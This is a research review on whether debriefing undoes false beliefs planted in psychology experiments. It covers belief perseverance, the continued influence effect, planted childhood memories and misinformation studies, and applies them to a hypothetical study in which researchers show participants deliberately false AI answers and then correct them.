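*When a Negative Experience Sticks With You* (Miketta and Friese, 2024) tested the revised outcome debriefing again, this time after social exclusion. Participants played Cyberball, an online ball-throwing game, supposedly with two other people but really with a computer program. Included participants received the ball about a third of the time, while excluded participants received it twice at the start of a 50-throw game and never again.

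The debriefing explained that the other players and their universities were made up and that a program had controlled the game. Before continuing, participants had to confirm that they fully understood this and that they had not actually been excluded, and all of them did.

Mood hardly recovered after debriefing. Across two experiments with 177 students, exclusion reduced positive mood by 0.65 standard deviations both among students who had not yet read the debriefing and among those who had. The effect on negative mood was 0.77 before the debriefing and 0.67 after it. In the second experiment, 52 students answered a follow-up survey, half of them within about 11 hours of leaving. The excluded students were still more preoccupied with the game and more upset by it than the included students.

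This is weak evidence of belief perseverance in people who knew the truth. The confirmation shows very little, since participants could not continue without it. The researchers also measured mood and self-esteem, not whether anyone still felt that real people had rejected them.

Earlier research that Miketta and Friese cite also suggests that Cyberball may hurt people just as much when they know beforehand that they are playing against a computer. If so, the bad mood does not depend on a false belief, and correcting the belief can't be expected to remove it.

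The experiments show that researchers can't assume people who understand a debriefing feel fine. Miketta and Friese reviewed 39 Cyberball studies published in 2021 and found that none reported whether its debriefing had worked. They recommend treating a debriefing as a second experimental manipulation that has to be at least as strong as the first.

### How well have the findings held up?

The most directly supported finding is that outcome debriefing alone fails to correct false impressions. McFarland and colleagues reproduced this result with the original task 32 years later. Miketta calls belief perseverance very robust and cites experiments on other subjects, including people's continued belief in retracted scientific findings.

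Revised outcome debriefing has had more mixed results. It worked with the suicide notes, seemed to do nothing for self-perception in Miketta's first experiment, and may have removed most of the false impression in the fourth. These results may not conflict, because the deceptions differed in how much they hurt and in how much real experience lay behind them. But the experiments can't separate these explanations. The groups also had only about 20 to 30 students each, and all of Miketta's participants came from a German university.

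Miketta also mentions a student project with 80 participants in which the fake intelligence test, for unknown reasons, did not affect mood, self-esteem or self-perception, so a debriefing had nothing to undo. If the researchers had measured only debriefed students, they might have concluded that the debriefing had been completely successful.

### From self-image to beliefs about the world

Someone who reads a false AI answer about a water filter learns nothing about their own abilities. There are reasons to think a false belief about the filter could be either easier or harder to correct than a belief about oneself.

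Observers in the suicide-note experiment also kept their false impressions of somebody else, which is a reason for pessimism. Miketta describes a later experiment by Guenther and Alicke (2008) that compared observers with the people who received the feedback. After the researchers retracted praise, both groups held on to the false impression equally. After they retracted criticism, the observers held on to it more. People seem more willing to give up a bad impression of themselves than of someone else. Someone who reads in an AI answer that the town's engineers are careless is in the observer's position, with no pride at stake to make the correction easier to accept.

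Studies of false memories are more hopeful, at least for belief. Greenspan and Loftus describe an experiment by Otgaar and colleagues (2013) in which a suggestive interview led some people to remember a childhood hot-air balloon ride that never happened. After a debriefing, more than half of these people gave up the memory. Another 38% stopped believing in the ride but kept some of the memory, and only one person still both believed in it and remembered it. One participant accepted that the ride had not taken place but added, "I really still have images of the balloon." Results were worse in another study, where nearly 40% of schoolchildren still strongly endorsed a false memory of either choking on candy or being abducted by a UFO after debriefing.

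Greenspan and Loftus's own experiments are closer to the case of a false AI answer, because the false beliefs concerned an event that participants had only watched. In the first, 373 students saw a 45-second video of a theft in a park. Some then answered questions that falsely described a woman's grey jacket as red and the stolen wallet as a camera. About a week later, some participants still gave the false answers even though the researchers had debriefed them in person.

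The second experiment, run online with 439 people, compared that typical debriefing with a fuller one that gave more detail about the false information and explained how memory errors occur. When the fuller debriefing also named and described the false details, misled participants were no longer more likely to give the false answers.

Researchers who hand out invented test scores can tell participants that the scores were false, but they can't supply the true ones, because nobody knows how perceptive the participants really are. A debriefing can, however, supply the colour of a jacket or the result of a real inspection.

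## Why can a belief outlast the evidence for it?

Researchers have proposed five main reasons why people keep part of a belief after learning that the evidence for it was worthless. Several can apply to the same person, and they need different corrections. For instance, a reminder helps readers who have forgotten the debriefing but not those who never trusted it.

### People explain the claim, and the explanation stays

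People who read something surprising often work out why it might be true. Someone who reads in an AI answer that a town's water filter failed might reason that towns tend to hire the cheapest contractor. Finding out that the answer was fiction does not refute that reasoning, so a failure still seems likely to the reader.

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, tested this idea with an invented link between risk-taking and success as a firefighter. Sixty Stanford students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter and their answers to five dilemmas. In one version the successful firefighter preferred the risky options, and in the other the cautious ones. All of the students then wrote a page explaining the link. Two-thirds of them then read a debriefing explaining that the researchers had made up the evidence, had given other students the opposite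 version, and did not know the true relationship.

In a second experiment with another 60 students, only some had to write an explanation. At the end of both experiments, the students estimated how often successful and unsuccessful firefighters would choose the risky option in five new dilemmas. The table shows the difference between the two estimates in percentage points. A positive number means students expected the successful firefighters to take more risks.

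| Group | Read that risk-takers succeed | Read that cautious people succeed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: explained, not debriefed | 41.8 | −10.9 | 52.7 |
| Experiment 1: explained, debriefed | 31.7 | −5.5 | 37.2 |
| Experiment 2: no explanation, not debriefed | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Experiment 2: no explanation, debriefed | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |
| Experiment 2: explained, debriefed | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |

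In the first experiment, about 70% of the gap remained after the debriefing. Ten other students, who took part in separate sessions and never saw the two cases, gave an average answer of 19.4. One debriefed group therefore ended up about 12 points above that average, and the other about 25 points below it.

Anderson and colleagues overstated the result of this experiment when they wrote that the beliefs survived "virtually intact". The averages did move, and the groups of 10 to 20 students were too small to show whether the change was real. In the second experiment, the debriefing clearly helped. It left 45% of the gap among students who had not written an explanation and 84% among those who had.

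This is good evidence that belief in a claim is harder to undo after people have explained it. The reason is less clear, because the second experiment had no group that wrote an explanation but was not debriefed. Writing may have made the belief more resistant to debriefing, or it may only have made the belief stronger beforehand.

The students did not seem to doubt the debriefing. In interviews afterwards, they all described it correctly and none voiced suspicion. They thought the link they had read about happened to be true. One student who had read that risk-takers succeed warned the researchers that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative", although students in the other group had come to believe it was negative.

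If people hold on to false feedback because they have explained it to themselves, then distracting them should prevent perseverance. Fleming and Arrowood (1979) found that it did. This fits the explanation account, although distracted people may also pay less attention to the feedback in the first place.

### False information can work without anyone believing it

The explanation account fits best when people believe a claim for a while before they learn the truth. Wegner, Coulton and Wenzlaff (1985) removed that period by warning participants that the feedback was false before they received it, and the feedback still affected their judgements. The researchers argue that information people know to be false can shape judgement directly, so a false impression does not need an explanation to support it.

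This weakens the explanation account but doesn't refute it. Anderson and colleagues cite a 1977 experiment in which people who explained a merely possible event in someone's life came to think it more likely. People might therefore explain feedback even when they know it is false. McFarland and colleagues suspected that a false score could also act as the starting point for a guess, which a number can do whether or not anyone believes it.

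Warnings have also had limited success with false news stories. Connor Desai and Reimers (2019), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, cite work in which retracted claims kept influencing people who had been warned about this "continued influence effect". The experiments in *Vaccination against misinformation* reduced the effect through inoculation, a more thorough preparation that trains people to resist misleading arguments. But researchers who want to measure how much an AI answer misleads ordinary readers can't train them to resist it first.

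### A retraction can leave a gap in the story

Most experiments on the continued influence effect use a news story in which the false claim explains an event. In the best-known one, by Johnson and Seifert (1994), people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire that may have started with a short circuit in a closet. They read that the closet had contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and later read a correction that it had been empty. A comparison group learned straight away that it was empty. Both groups remembered the story equally well, but those who had read about the paint and cylinders referred to them more when they explained the fire.

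In *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023) repeated this experiment online with 44 French speakers. For each of six questions, participants divided ten points among four possible answers. The misled group gave 21.7 of the 60 points to answers based on the retracted claim. The comparison group gave them 15.8, about what an even split would produce. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations, less than half of the 1.52 in the original experiment. With so few participants, the true effect could be anywhere from 0.08 to 1.29.

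Connor Desai and Reimers had earlier found no difference between their misled group and their comparison group. However, the comparison group had read that "a closet reportedly containing cans of oil paint and gas cylinders" had been empty. The retraction may have worked completely in the misled group, or the denial alone may have been enough to make everyone think of the cans, as Wegner and colleagues would predict. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

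The usual explanation for Johnson and Seifert's result is that the retraction removes the cause of the fire without supplying another, and readers prefer a discredited explanation to none. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that the effect is stronger when the false claim is central to understanding what caused the event. The effect is weaker when the retraction offers another cause, but it often persists even then. The introduction to *Did he or didn't he*, a 2025 study of retracted allegations about people, describes mixed results for such allegations and suggests that they may keep their influence only when they fit what else people know about the person.

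Explaining where the false claim came from does not seem to fill the gap. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, showed 365 people the warehouse story as a series of tweets. Some read a plain correction, and others also learned that the claim about the closet had been a mistake or a lie, which did not tell them what caused the fire. All three corrections cut references to the paint and cylinders to about a third, with no detectable difference between them.

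The size of the effect also depends on the story, and nobody has established why. In a second experiment with 158 people, a plain correction cut references to the false claim by a factor of about 3 in the warehouse story and about 19 in a story with the same structure about a van crash and a supposedly drunk driver.

A retraction may also fail to correct what people have already concluded from the claim. A reader might have decided, for instance, that the warehouse's owners were careless. In *Memory and Discredited Information*, Johnson and Seifert describe and question an earlier view that such conclusions persist because people can't trace and change every one they drew before the retraction.

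### People may remember the claim and forget the correction

In the sleeper effect, a message that people at first discount becomes more persuasive over time, because they remember the message but lose track of why they discounted it. A participant who fully accepted that the AI answer was fiction might remember months later only that something was wrong with a water filter.

Forgetting can't explain most of the effect in experiments that test people immediately. In the first of the 2022 experiments, 13% to 20% of people in each correction group did not recall the correction, while 23% to 28% recalled it and still blamed the paint and cylinders at least once. In the second experiment, 50% to 81% did so for the warehouse story, but that version listed flammable substances among the common causes of industrial fires, which may have prompted some answers. Neither experiment had a never-exposed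 control group to settle this.

Forgetting the debriefing could matter more after a delay. In the experiments by Greenspan and Loftus, some people still gave false answers about a theft when tested a week after an in-person debriefing. They may have forgotten the debriefing, or they may never have fully revised their memory of the theft.

Hey and colleagues compared these two possibilities. They had 435 people read about a waterworks that shut down after fish died in the river. One reporter blamed a pharmaceutical company for dumping chemicals, and another later said there was no evidence of this. Each reporter was either a journalist with a record of accuracy or a blogger with a record of errors. Half the participants learned each reporter's record just before reading the statement. The rest learned it only after reading the statement and answering questions about the story. Everyone then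 did other tasks for 45 minutes before judging whether the company was to blame.

The reporters' records mattered only to people who had known them beforehand. In that half of the study, a retraction from the journalist reduced agreement with the false claim by about 0.6 standard deviations more than one from the blogger, while in the other half the difference was close to zero. If people reach such a judgement by recalling the claim and the retraction and weighing them up, the records should have mattered in both halves.

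People seem to have formed an understanding of the event as they read and not revised it when they later learned more about the sources. They may instead have forgotten the later information, which Hey and colleagues consider unlikely but can't rule out. Because everyone read both the claim and the retraction, the study shows what makes a retraction stronger or weaker, but not how much of the false belief remained.

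### Why trust someone who has just admitted to deceiving you?

In a debriefing, the researchers correct a false claim that they made themselves, which gives participants a reason to distrust the correction. This differs from the waterworks story, where one reporter made the false claim and another corrected it. But people can reject a correction even without this reason for suspicion. O'Rear and Radvansky (2020) had people read that the passengers in a minibus accident were elderly, and then corrected this detail. More than 40% of those who remembered the correction did not believe it.

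Admitting to a lie could make people surer that the claim was false, but also more suspicious of the correction. Connor Desai and Reimers suggest that these two reactions may have cancelled out in their experiments. This is a guess, and their data don't rule out a real difference. In the first experiment, people who learned that the claim was a lie could plausibly have made anywhere from a third fewer to 50% more references to it than people who received a plain correction.

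Hey and colleagues' waterworks experiment gives researchers another reason not to rely only on admitting at the end that they instructed the AI to mislead. That admission is late information about a source, and late information about a reporter's past errors had no effect on participants. The comparison is imperfect because a debriefing tells people that the specific answer they read was unreliable, not only that its source had made errors before.

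### When is it reasonable to keep part of the belief?

Some of what looks like perseverance may be sensible caution. The reader in the water-filter example began with a 50% belief that the filter had failed, and the AI answer raised this to 80%. A reader who is certain that the researchers made the answer up, without regard to the facts, should return to 50%. One who is only 90% sure should take a weighted average of the two figures:

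0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 80% = 53%

The reader can reasonably keep the extra three points, but only severe distrust of the debriefing could justify keeping many more. For a belief of 60% to be reasonable on these grounds, the reader would have to think there was a one-in-three chance that the answer was genuine.

Before the retraction, a reader may also have thought of real reasons for the belief. Suppose the false answer reminded the reader that the town's last building project had gone badly, and that this is 1.5 times as likely if the filter failed as if it passed. That raises a 50% belief, or odds of 1 to 1, to odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60%. The reader should stay at 60% even after a fully trusted retraction, because the earlier project is still evidence that the filter failed.

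Anderson and colleagues accept that perseverance can be reasonable in this way, but they point out that their two groups held opposite beliefs about firefighters, which could not both be right. People search for reasons on one side only. Someone who reads that the filter failed thinks of reasons why filters fail, while someone who reads that it passed thinks of reasons why they work. Each may reason well from what comes to mind, but the false answer still caused the difference between them. Researchers who find a residual effect therefore have something to correct, even if no participant has made a mistake.

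Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch (2019), in *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation*, argue that psychologists have been too quick to call it irrational when misinformation continues to influence people after a retraction. The right response depends on how reliable the sources of the original claim and the retraction are, and whether they are independent of each other. In a debriefing, they are not independent. In the same team's later paper, *The rational continued influence of misinformation* (2020), many participants accepted assumptions under which some continued influence is rational, but very few managed the full calculation. Rational caution is therefore unlikely to explain all the influence that remains after a retraction.

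### What each cause means for a debriefing

If participants have explained the claim to themselves, telling them that the evidence was fictitious does not remove their explanation. Anderson and colleagues suggested asking people to explain the opposite, either after the debriefing or at the start of the study, but they did not test this. A participant in the filter study, for example, could write down why a new filter might well pass its inspection. If researchers know the true answer, it is simpler to tell participants, because once they are convinced that the filter passed, their reasons to suspect that it failed no longer matter.

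Information can still influence people after it has been denied, which is another reason for researchers to state what is true and not only what is false. They should also name the claim they are correcting. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (2026), reminding readers of the original claim while retracting it reduced its influence.

If the AI answer attributed the town's cloudy water to a failed filter, the debriefing should give the real cause, such as air in the pipes. This matters less for an isolated false fact, because retracting it leaves nothing unexplained.

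Researchers can guard against forgetting by giving participants something to keep or sending them a reminder. "The filter passed its inspection" is a better reminder than "the answer about the failed filter was false", because someone who partly forgets the second sentence may remember only that the filter failed.

Participants who distrust the researchers need evidence that does not depend on the researchers' word, such as a link to the inspection report. Hey and colleagues' results suggest that, before participants read the correction, researchers should show them why they can trust it.

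Telling readers the true answer does not by itself solve the problem of distrust. Suppose a misled reader is 90% sure that the researchers are telling the truth when they say the filter passed, and would otherwise still be 80% sure that it failed, as the AI answer claimed. The reader's belief that it failed should fall to 0.1 × 80%, or 8%. For someone who trusts the researchers equally but never saw the AI answer, that belief should fall to 0.1 × 50%, or 5%. Both now have a roughly accurate view of the filter, but they are still three points apart, as they were after the bare retraction.

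## Does debriefing work after invented news and political misinformation?

Researchers disagree about whether debriefing works after people read misleading news. Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, concluded that researchers can safely study misinformation on sensitive topics if they debrief people carefully. Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, found that people who read political misinformation were often still worse informed after a debriefing than if they had never seen it.

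The two teams tested different kinds of debriefing. Clayton and colleagues got their pessimistic result with a standard debriefing, a general notice, usually at the end of a study, that some of its content was false. Greene and Murphy used a specific debriefing, which identifies each false claim and gives the correct facts. In the water-filter study, readers given a standard debriefing might learn that some of the AI answers were inaccurate. Readers given a specific debriefing would learn that the answer about the filter was false, that the filter passed its inspection in July, and where to find the inspector's report.

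### What a general notice leaves behind

Clayton and colleagues recruited 1,827 people online and repeated earlier experiments on misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines and elections. One group read the misinformation and answered questions before any debriefing. Another read the misinformation and then a standard debriefing before answering the questions. A control group read harmless material instead.

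Without a debriefing, the misinformation raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points compared with the control group. Among people who had read the debriefing, hesitancy was still 8.4 points above the control group (95% confidence interval about 3 to 14). The standard debriefing therefore almost certainly failed to remove all of the misinformation's effect.

It is harder to say whether the debriefing helped at all. Hesitancy was 5.9 points lower in the debriefed group than in the group that had not yet been told, but this difference was not statistically significant. That does not show that the debriefing did nothing. The standard error was 3.6 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of

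5.9 ± 1.96 × 3.6 = −1.2 to 13.0

The best single estimate is that the debriefing removed about two-fifths of the effect, but this range runs from making people slightly more hesitant to removing nine-tenths of the effect.

The experiment also had little chance of detecting a moderately effective debriefing. A reduction of less than about 7 points, half of the 14.3 points the misinformation had added, would not have been statistically significant. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, the debriefing would have needed to remove about 10 of those 14.3 points.

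The election misinformation had no detectable effect in the full sample, so there was no measured effect for the debriefing to reverse. Among Republicans, who already trusted elections less, the debriefing failed on several measures.

Standard debriefings worked better for nonpolitical myths, such as the claim that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres. In a separate experiment with 1,739 people, all the estimates pointed towards more accurate beliefs after the debriefing. Clayton and colleagues suggest this is because people rarely hold strong opinions on such matters. That is plausible, but the experiments differed in more than topic, because these participants were recruited from a different online platform.

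The most direct comparison of the two kinds of debriefing is a 2025 preprint, *Debriefings in Misinformation Research Should Include Fact-Checks to Reduce False Beliefs*. The researchers gave 896 people in the United States either no debriefing, a standard one, or a specific one with fact-checks and links to sources. Only the specific debriefing significantly reduced belief in the false news. The standard one slightly reduced belief in the true news, an overcorrection. People who are told that some of what they read was false, but not which parts, may doubt all of it.

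Warnings outside the laboratory may have the same drawback. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) reported three experiments on fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation, with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. They were concerned that all three interventions could make people doubt accurate information too. Fact-checks address specific claims, so making a warning specific may not remove the risk completely.

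Older research also supports specific debriefings. Greene and colleagues' review of misinformation studies cites an experiment by Misra (1992) in which an explicit, specific debriefing reduced belief in false information and a conventional one did not. Research on corrections in general shows a similar pattern. The Association for Psychological Science's *Counterarguments Are Critical to Debunking Misinformation* describes a meta-analysis of experiments on corrections. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, concludes that simply calling a claim false is largely ineffective.

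Greenspan and Loftus showed that the benefit of a specific debriefing can be narrow. In their online experiment about a filmed theft, the fuller debriefing told students that the thief had not stolen a camera, but did not mention the false detail about the colour of a woman's jacket. The table shows how many of the misled students who first gave a false answer repeated it about a week later.

| False answer | No debriefing | Typical debriefing | Fuller debriefing |
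|---|---|---|---|
| The thief stole a camera (named in the fuller debriefing) | 76% | 65% | 18% |
| The jacket was red (never named) | 77% | 78% | 74% |

The students rated both debriefings 4.4 out of 5 for explaining what had really happened in the study, even though the typical one was much worse. In the experiment with 896 people, both kinds of debriefing made participants feel less manipulated, but only one corrected their false beliefs. A researcher who asks only whether the debriefing was clear may therefore miss that participants are still misinformed.

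### COVID-19 stories, one week later

In May 2020, Greene and Murphy recruited readers of an Irish news website. Each person read four true stories about the pandemic and two of four invented ones. According to the invented stories:

- an ingredient of chilli peppers slowed the virus;
- coffee drinkers had milder symptoms;
- a drug company was ignoring complications from its vaccine;
- the programmers of Ireland's contact-tracing app had worked with Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy notorious for misusing Facebook data.

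In the debriefing, the researchers showed participants their two invented stories again, explained that the stories were made up, and added a true statement about each topic. A week later, 1,547 people rated all four invented stories, including two they had never seen. On a scale from 0 (definitely not true) to 100 (definitely true), the average rating had fallen from 28.9 to 20.6.

The corrections probably account for only part of this fall. At the follow-up, people gave the corrected stories an average of 18.9 and new false stories 22.1, although nobody had yet told them that the new ones were false. Belief in the corrected stories had fallen by about ten points, and belief in the new stories was about seven points below the same starting level. Participants probably read everything in the follow-up more suspiciously because they had learned that the researchers had invented news before.

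That leaves about three points for the corrections themselves, a small difference between stories that participants had been told were false and stories they knew nothing about. This suggests that many participants had forgotten the correction or never fully accepted it.

The results for memory were less favourable. Participants said whether they remembered hearing about each event, and the researchers did not count anyone who recognised it from the earlier survey. False memories fell overall, from 12% to 7.25%. But for every invented story, people who had seen it and then read the correction were more likely to "remember" the event than people who were new to it. For the vaccine story, the figures were 7.1% and 2.1%. The researchers assigned the stories at random, so the difference is good evidence of a residual effect on memory. The effect may be fairly harmless, because some people had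 probably forgotten where they read the story and others remembered it without believing it.

At the end of the follow-up, Greene and Murphy debriefed everyone again, this time about all four stories, and then asked what they still believed. Between 5% and 7% believed each of the stories about chilli peppers, coffee and the vaccine, but 21.6% believed the one about the contact-tracing app. Some of these people had read two corrections of it, while others had first seen the story that day and read only one.

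The wording of the correction may be part of the reason. In the first debriefing, the researchers told participants that there was "no known association" between the app and Cambridge Analytica. A reader who already distrusts the app can accept that and still suspect an undiscovered one. The story was also the most convincing of the four from the start, with about 28% of participants rating it more likely true than false.

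The invented stories seem to have had no harmful effect on people's plans after the debriefing. A week later, those who had read the vaccine story were as willing to be vaccinated as those who had not. However, the stories had hardly changed anyone's plans even before the debriefing. The story about the app had reduced people's intention to download it by only about 5%. These results suggest that reading one short invented story does little harm, but they are a weak test of the debriefing.

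Greene and Murphy debriefed everyone who read the stories, because they were unwilling to leave people misinformed during a pandemic. They therefore cannot say how far belief would have fallen in a week without a correction.

### A referendum story, six months later

Murphy, Loftus and colleagues (2020), in *Fool Me Twice*, waited much longer. In the week before Ireland's 2018 referendum on abortion, participants read an invented story that either the Yes or the No campaign had to destroy illegal posters paid for by foreign lobby groups. In the debriefing, the researchers showed each person the story again with "FALSE" in front of it and told them not to let it affect their vote.

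Six months later, the researchers compared 630 of these people with 474 newcomers who had never taken part in the experiment. Of the returning participants, 14% reported a false memory of the poster story, compared with 24% when they first read it and 21% of the newcomers. Including people who believed the story without remembering it raised the follow-up figures to 22% for returning participants and 30% for newcomers.

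General suspicion seems to explain some of the difference, as in the COVID-19 study. Returning participants were less likely than newcomers to remember both a new invented story about Facebook (9% compared with 16%) and a real news story about Pope Francis (15% compared with 25%), although the two groups did equally well on a better-known real event. When the researchers warned everyone that some stories might be fake, 66% of returning participants and 62% of newcomers picked out the poster story, a difference too small to be reliable. Of the returning participants who explained their choices, only 5% mentioned the earlier survey.

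A comparison within the returning group is better evidence that the debriefing worked. At the follow-up, the researchers randomly assigned people to see either the version of the story they had read before or the version about the other campaign. If the original deception were still affecting their memory, people should have falsely remembered the familiar version more often, but 13% reported a false memory of the familiar version and 15% of the other one.

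People who saw the same true story twice remembered it 70% of the time, while those who saw a different one the second time remembered that one 44% of the time. Without a retraction, a single reading therefore still had a clear effect on memory six months later.

This comparison is imperfect because the two versions of the poster story were almost identical. Someone who had read about illegal Yes posters might find illegal No posters familiar too, which would hide a residual effect of the first story. Still, Murphy and colleagues found no sign that naming the false story again in a specific debriefing strengthened belief in it. This was a possible risk because people tend to find repeated claims more believable.

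The debriefing also seems to have worked only on the exact story it corrected, and apparently did not make people more careful about the same scandal when it involved the other campaign. Among people who saw that other version at the follow-up, 23% reported a false memory if the scandal hurt the side they opposed, and 8% if it hurt their own. Among those who saw the same version again, both figures were 13%.

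### A childhood event that never happened

The largest fall in belief came from a study of planted childhood memories, *Unringing the bell* (Greene, Ryan and colleagues, 2024). A relative of each participant, usually the mother, described family shopping trips from when the participant was about five. The researchers used these details to write a false story in which the child got lost in a shop and an elderly lady helped. They presented each of the 123 adult participants with their false story mixed in with three true events, and asked about all four in two video interviews.

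By the end of the second interview, 13.8% of participants said they remembered getting lost and another 52% said they believed it had happened. The interviewer then debriefed each person live. Participants first tried to guess which event was false. The interviewer then told them the answer, made clear that the researchers, not the relative, had invented the story, and explained the purpose of the study and how memories can become distorted.

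Belief fell to 6.8% immediately after the debriefing and was 8% among the 101 people who answered a survey three days later. False memories declined more slowly, from 13.8% to 11% after the debriefing and 6% three days later. Most people who still had a false memory right after the debriefing no longer believed it.

Some of the remaining believers may have been right, since children do get lost in shops. Of the eight people who still believed the story straight after the debriefing, four thought their relative was mistaken, and nobody accused the researchers of lying. Researchers can tell people that they invented a plausible event, but they cannot be certain that nothing like it happened.

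Social pressure is a bigger concern. In the follow-up survey, 17% of participants said they had probably or definitely exaggerated or gone along with the interviewer when discussing the false event. Someone who agrees to a false memory out of politeness may also retract it for the same reason. The researchers tried to limit this by having someone other than the interviewer send the survey.

An earlier experiment suggests that explaining how false memories arise is not enough to eliminate them. Oeberst and colleagues (2021), whose study Greene and colleagues summarise, used very suggestive interviews to plant false memories of childhood events. They then reminded participants that memories can come from photographs or other people's stories, and explained how people reconstruct the past. False memories fell from 56% to 23%, but about 60% of participants still accepted that the event had happened.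 A year later, after a full debriefing, about a quarter still believed in or remembered it. The interviews were more forceful than those in the shopping study, so debriefing alone does not explain the difference between the two results.

### A fact-check and a tick box

After finding that standard debriefings failed, Clayton and colleagues designed a replacement. Right after answering questions about the misinformation, participants read a detailed fact-check of what they had seen. They then had to select "I affirm" beside a statement saying they knew they had been exposed to false information for research. The statement ended with a correction, such as "There is no evidence that COVID-19 was created in a Chinese lab."

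The team tested this version on 2,789 people and again on 1,983 people from another platform. Both times, it made beliefs more accurate by over two points on a seven-point scale, an effect size of 1.25, which is very large for a short text. A standard debriefing had no discernible effect in either experiment.

It is unclear how much of this gain is a change of belief. The acknowledgement may have a real benefit if it makes people read the fact-check properly. But people also learn from it which answer the researchers consider correct, and they endorse that answer just before rating their beliefs. Someone who has just affirmed that there is no evidence for a claim would look inconsistent if they then rated it as likely. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how sincere or lasting the change was.

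People also had to affirm the statement whether or not they agreed with it. In the COVID-19 example, scientists and intelligence agencies still dispute whether the pandemic began with a laboratory accident, and a participant who thinks it did might select the button only to finish the survey. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking separately whether participants have read the correction and whether they agree with it. Participants who are not persuaded can then honestly confirm that they have read it.

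Researchers can also ask participants how surprised they are to learn that the claim was false. Greene and colleagues recommend this in their 2022 review as a way to make participants think about a correction. Unlike the tick box, this question does not require anyone to agree. A participant who answers "not at all surprised" might have already recognized that the claim was false, and one who is very surprised has at least noticed the correction.

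The fact-check probably accounts for much of the improvement. In the experiment with 896 people, a specific debriefing reduced false belief, and the study's abstract mentions fact-checks and source links but no acknowledgement. The two studies used different claims, participants and measures, so subtracting one result from the other would not show how much the acknowledgement tick box contributed.

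### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Correction | Comparison | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clayton and colleagues, vaccines | Standard | Randomly assigned people who saw harmless material | Minutes | Hesitancy 8.4 points higher |
| Clayton and colleagues, improved version | Fact-check and acknowledgement | Standard debriefing or no information | Minutes | Accuracy over 2 points higher out of 7 |
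| Greene and Murphy, COVID-19 stories | Specific | Invented stories that people had not seen before | One week | Truth rating 18.9, compared with 22.1 |
| Murphy and colleagues, referendum | Specific | Newly recruited people | Six months | False memory 14%, compared with 21% |
| Greene and colleagues, childhood event | Specific, in a live conversation | The same people before debriefing | Three days | Belief 8%, compared with 52% |

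The format of the debriefing explains much of the disagreement between studies. The more encouraging results all come from specific debriefings, while the clearest failures come from standard ones. Greene and Murphy's title is accurate only if "debriefing" means the careful, specific kind, which most researchers do not report using.

Politics also seems to matter, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Murphy and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis in which political misinformation was especially hard to correct, but they found little sign that their own invented political scandal did lasting damage. Whether the false claim supports what people already think may matter more. In the referendum study, participants were still about twice as likely after the debriefing to report a false memory of the poster story if it matched their views.

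The studies also measured different outcomes. Greene and Murphy asked participants whether particular stories were true, while Clayton and colleagues' most striking result concerns willingness to be vaccinated. Someone can accept that a story about a vaccine was false and still feel uneasy about the vaccine. Van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Combatting the persuasive effects of misinformation* that researchers have focused too much on whether people think misinformation is accurate, and too little on the attitudes and intentions it changes. If so, a debriefing can look successful because researchers tested only beliefs about accuracy, which are easier to correct.

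The deceptions also differed in strength. Clayton and colleagues' vaccine misinformation raised hesitancy by 14.3 points. Greene and Murphy's invented stories had small and inconsistent effects on people's plans. Fewer than 10% of participants believed any of them except the one about the app, which left less for the debriefing to correct.

The same result can count as a success or a failure, depending on the comparison. Without a control group, Clayton and colleagues would have reported only that debriefed people were less hesitant than misled ones, which is encouraging but uncertain.

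Neither follow-up of invented news could rule out a small residual effect on belief, because neither team compared debriefed participants with people who had learned the facts without being misled.

The delay before researchers measure beliefs can make a debriefing look more or less effective. Clayton and colleagues asked people about their beliefs within minutes, before anyone had time to forget the correction. After six months, a participant might have forgotten the correction, the false story, or both. Murphy and colleagues accept that ordinary forgetting could explain some of their result, and Greene and Murphy chose a one-week interval partly to reduce this problem.

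People who return for a follow-up may also be unusually well disposed towards the researchers. Of the 4,228 people who completed the original COVID-19 study, only 2,282 left a valid email address and 1,547 were included in the analysis. Those who resented the deception or doubted the debriefing had less reason to come back. Greene and Murphy compared the same people at both times, so the dropouts cannot have caused the fall in average ratings, but they may have been harder to convince than those who returned. Murphy and colleagues' returning participants were even more committed, having signed up for a year of surveys.

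The childhood-memory study has less of this problem because 101 of its 123 participants returned. Eight of them still believed the false event. Even if all 22 missing participants had believed it too, the total would be 30 of 123 (24%), less than half the proportion who believed it before the debriefing.

### Which parts of a debriefing do the work?

Researchers have tested only a few parts of a debriefing separately, one of which is how soon it happens. In a study by Clayton and colleagues, the main change was to debrief people immediately after they answered the questions. This worked for Democrats but not for the sample as a whole, so an early debriefing is not enough.

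When a correction appears also matters. Brashier and colleagues labelled news headlines as true or false before, during or after people read them, in two experiments with 2,683 participants. According to their abstract, reproduced in Bownds (2021), *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, labels that came after the headline did most to help people tell true from false a week later. This is encouraging for debriefing, which always comes afterwards. However, Brashier and colleagues labelled each headline as people went along, while a debriefing may correct a dozen claims at the end of a session.

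There is good evidence against relying on a general explanation of how people come to believe false things. Everyone who read Greenspan and Loftus's fuller debriefing learned how memory errors occur, but this did not correct the misinformation about the jacket, which the debriefing never mentioned. The evidence that naming a false detail is enough by itself is less certain. The researchers named the stolen item only in the fuller debriefing, so the explanation may have made the correction more convincing. They also named the same item for everyone, and a mistake about a stolen wallet may be easier to correct than one about the colour of a jacket. In earlier experiments they cite, naming the false detail did not always help.

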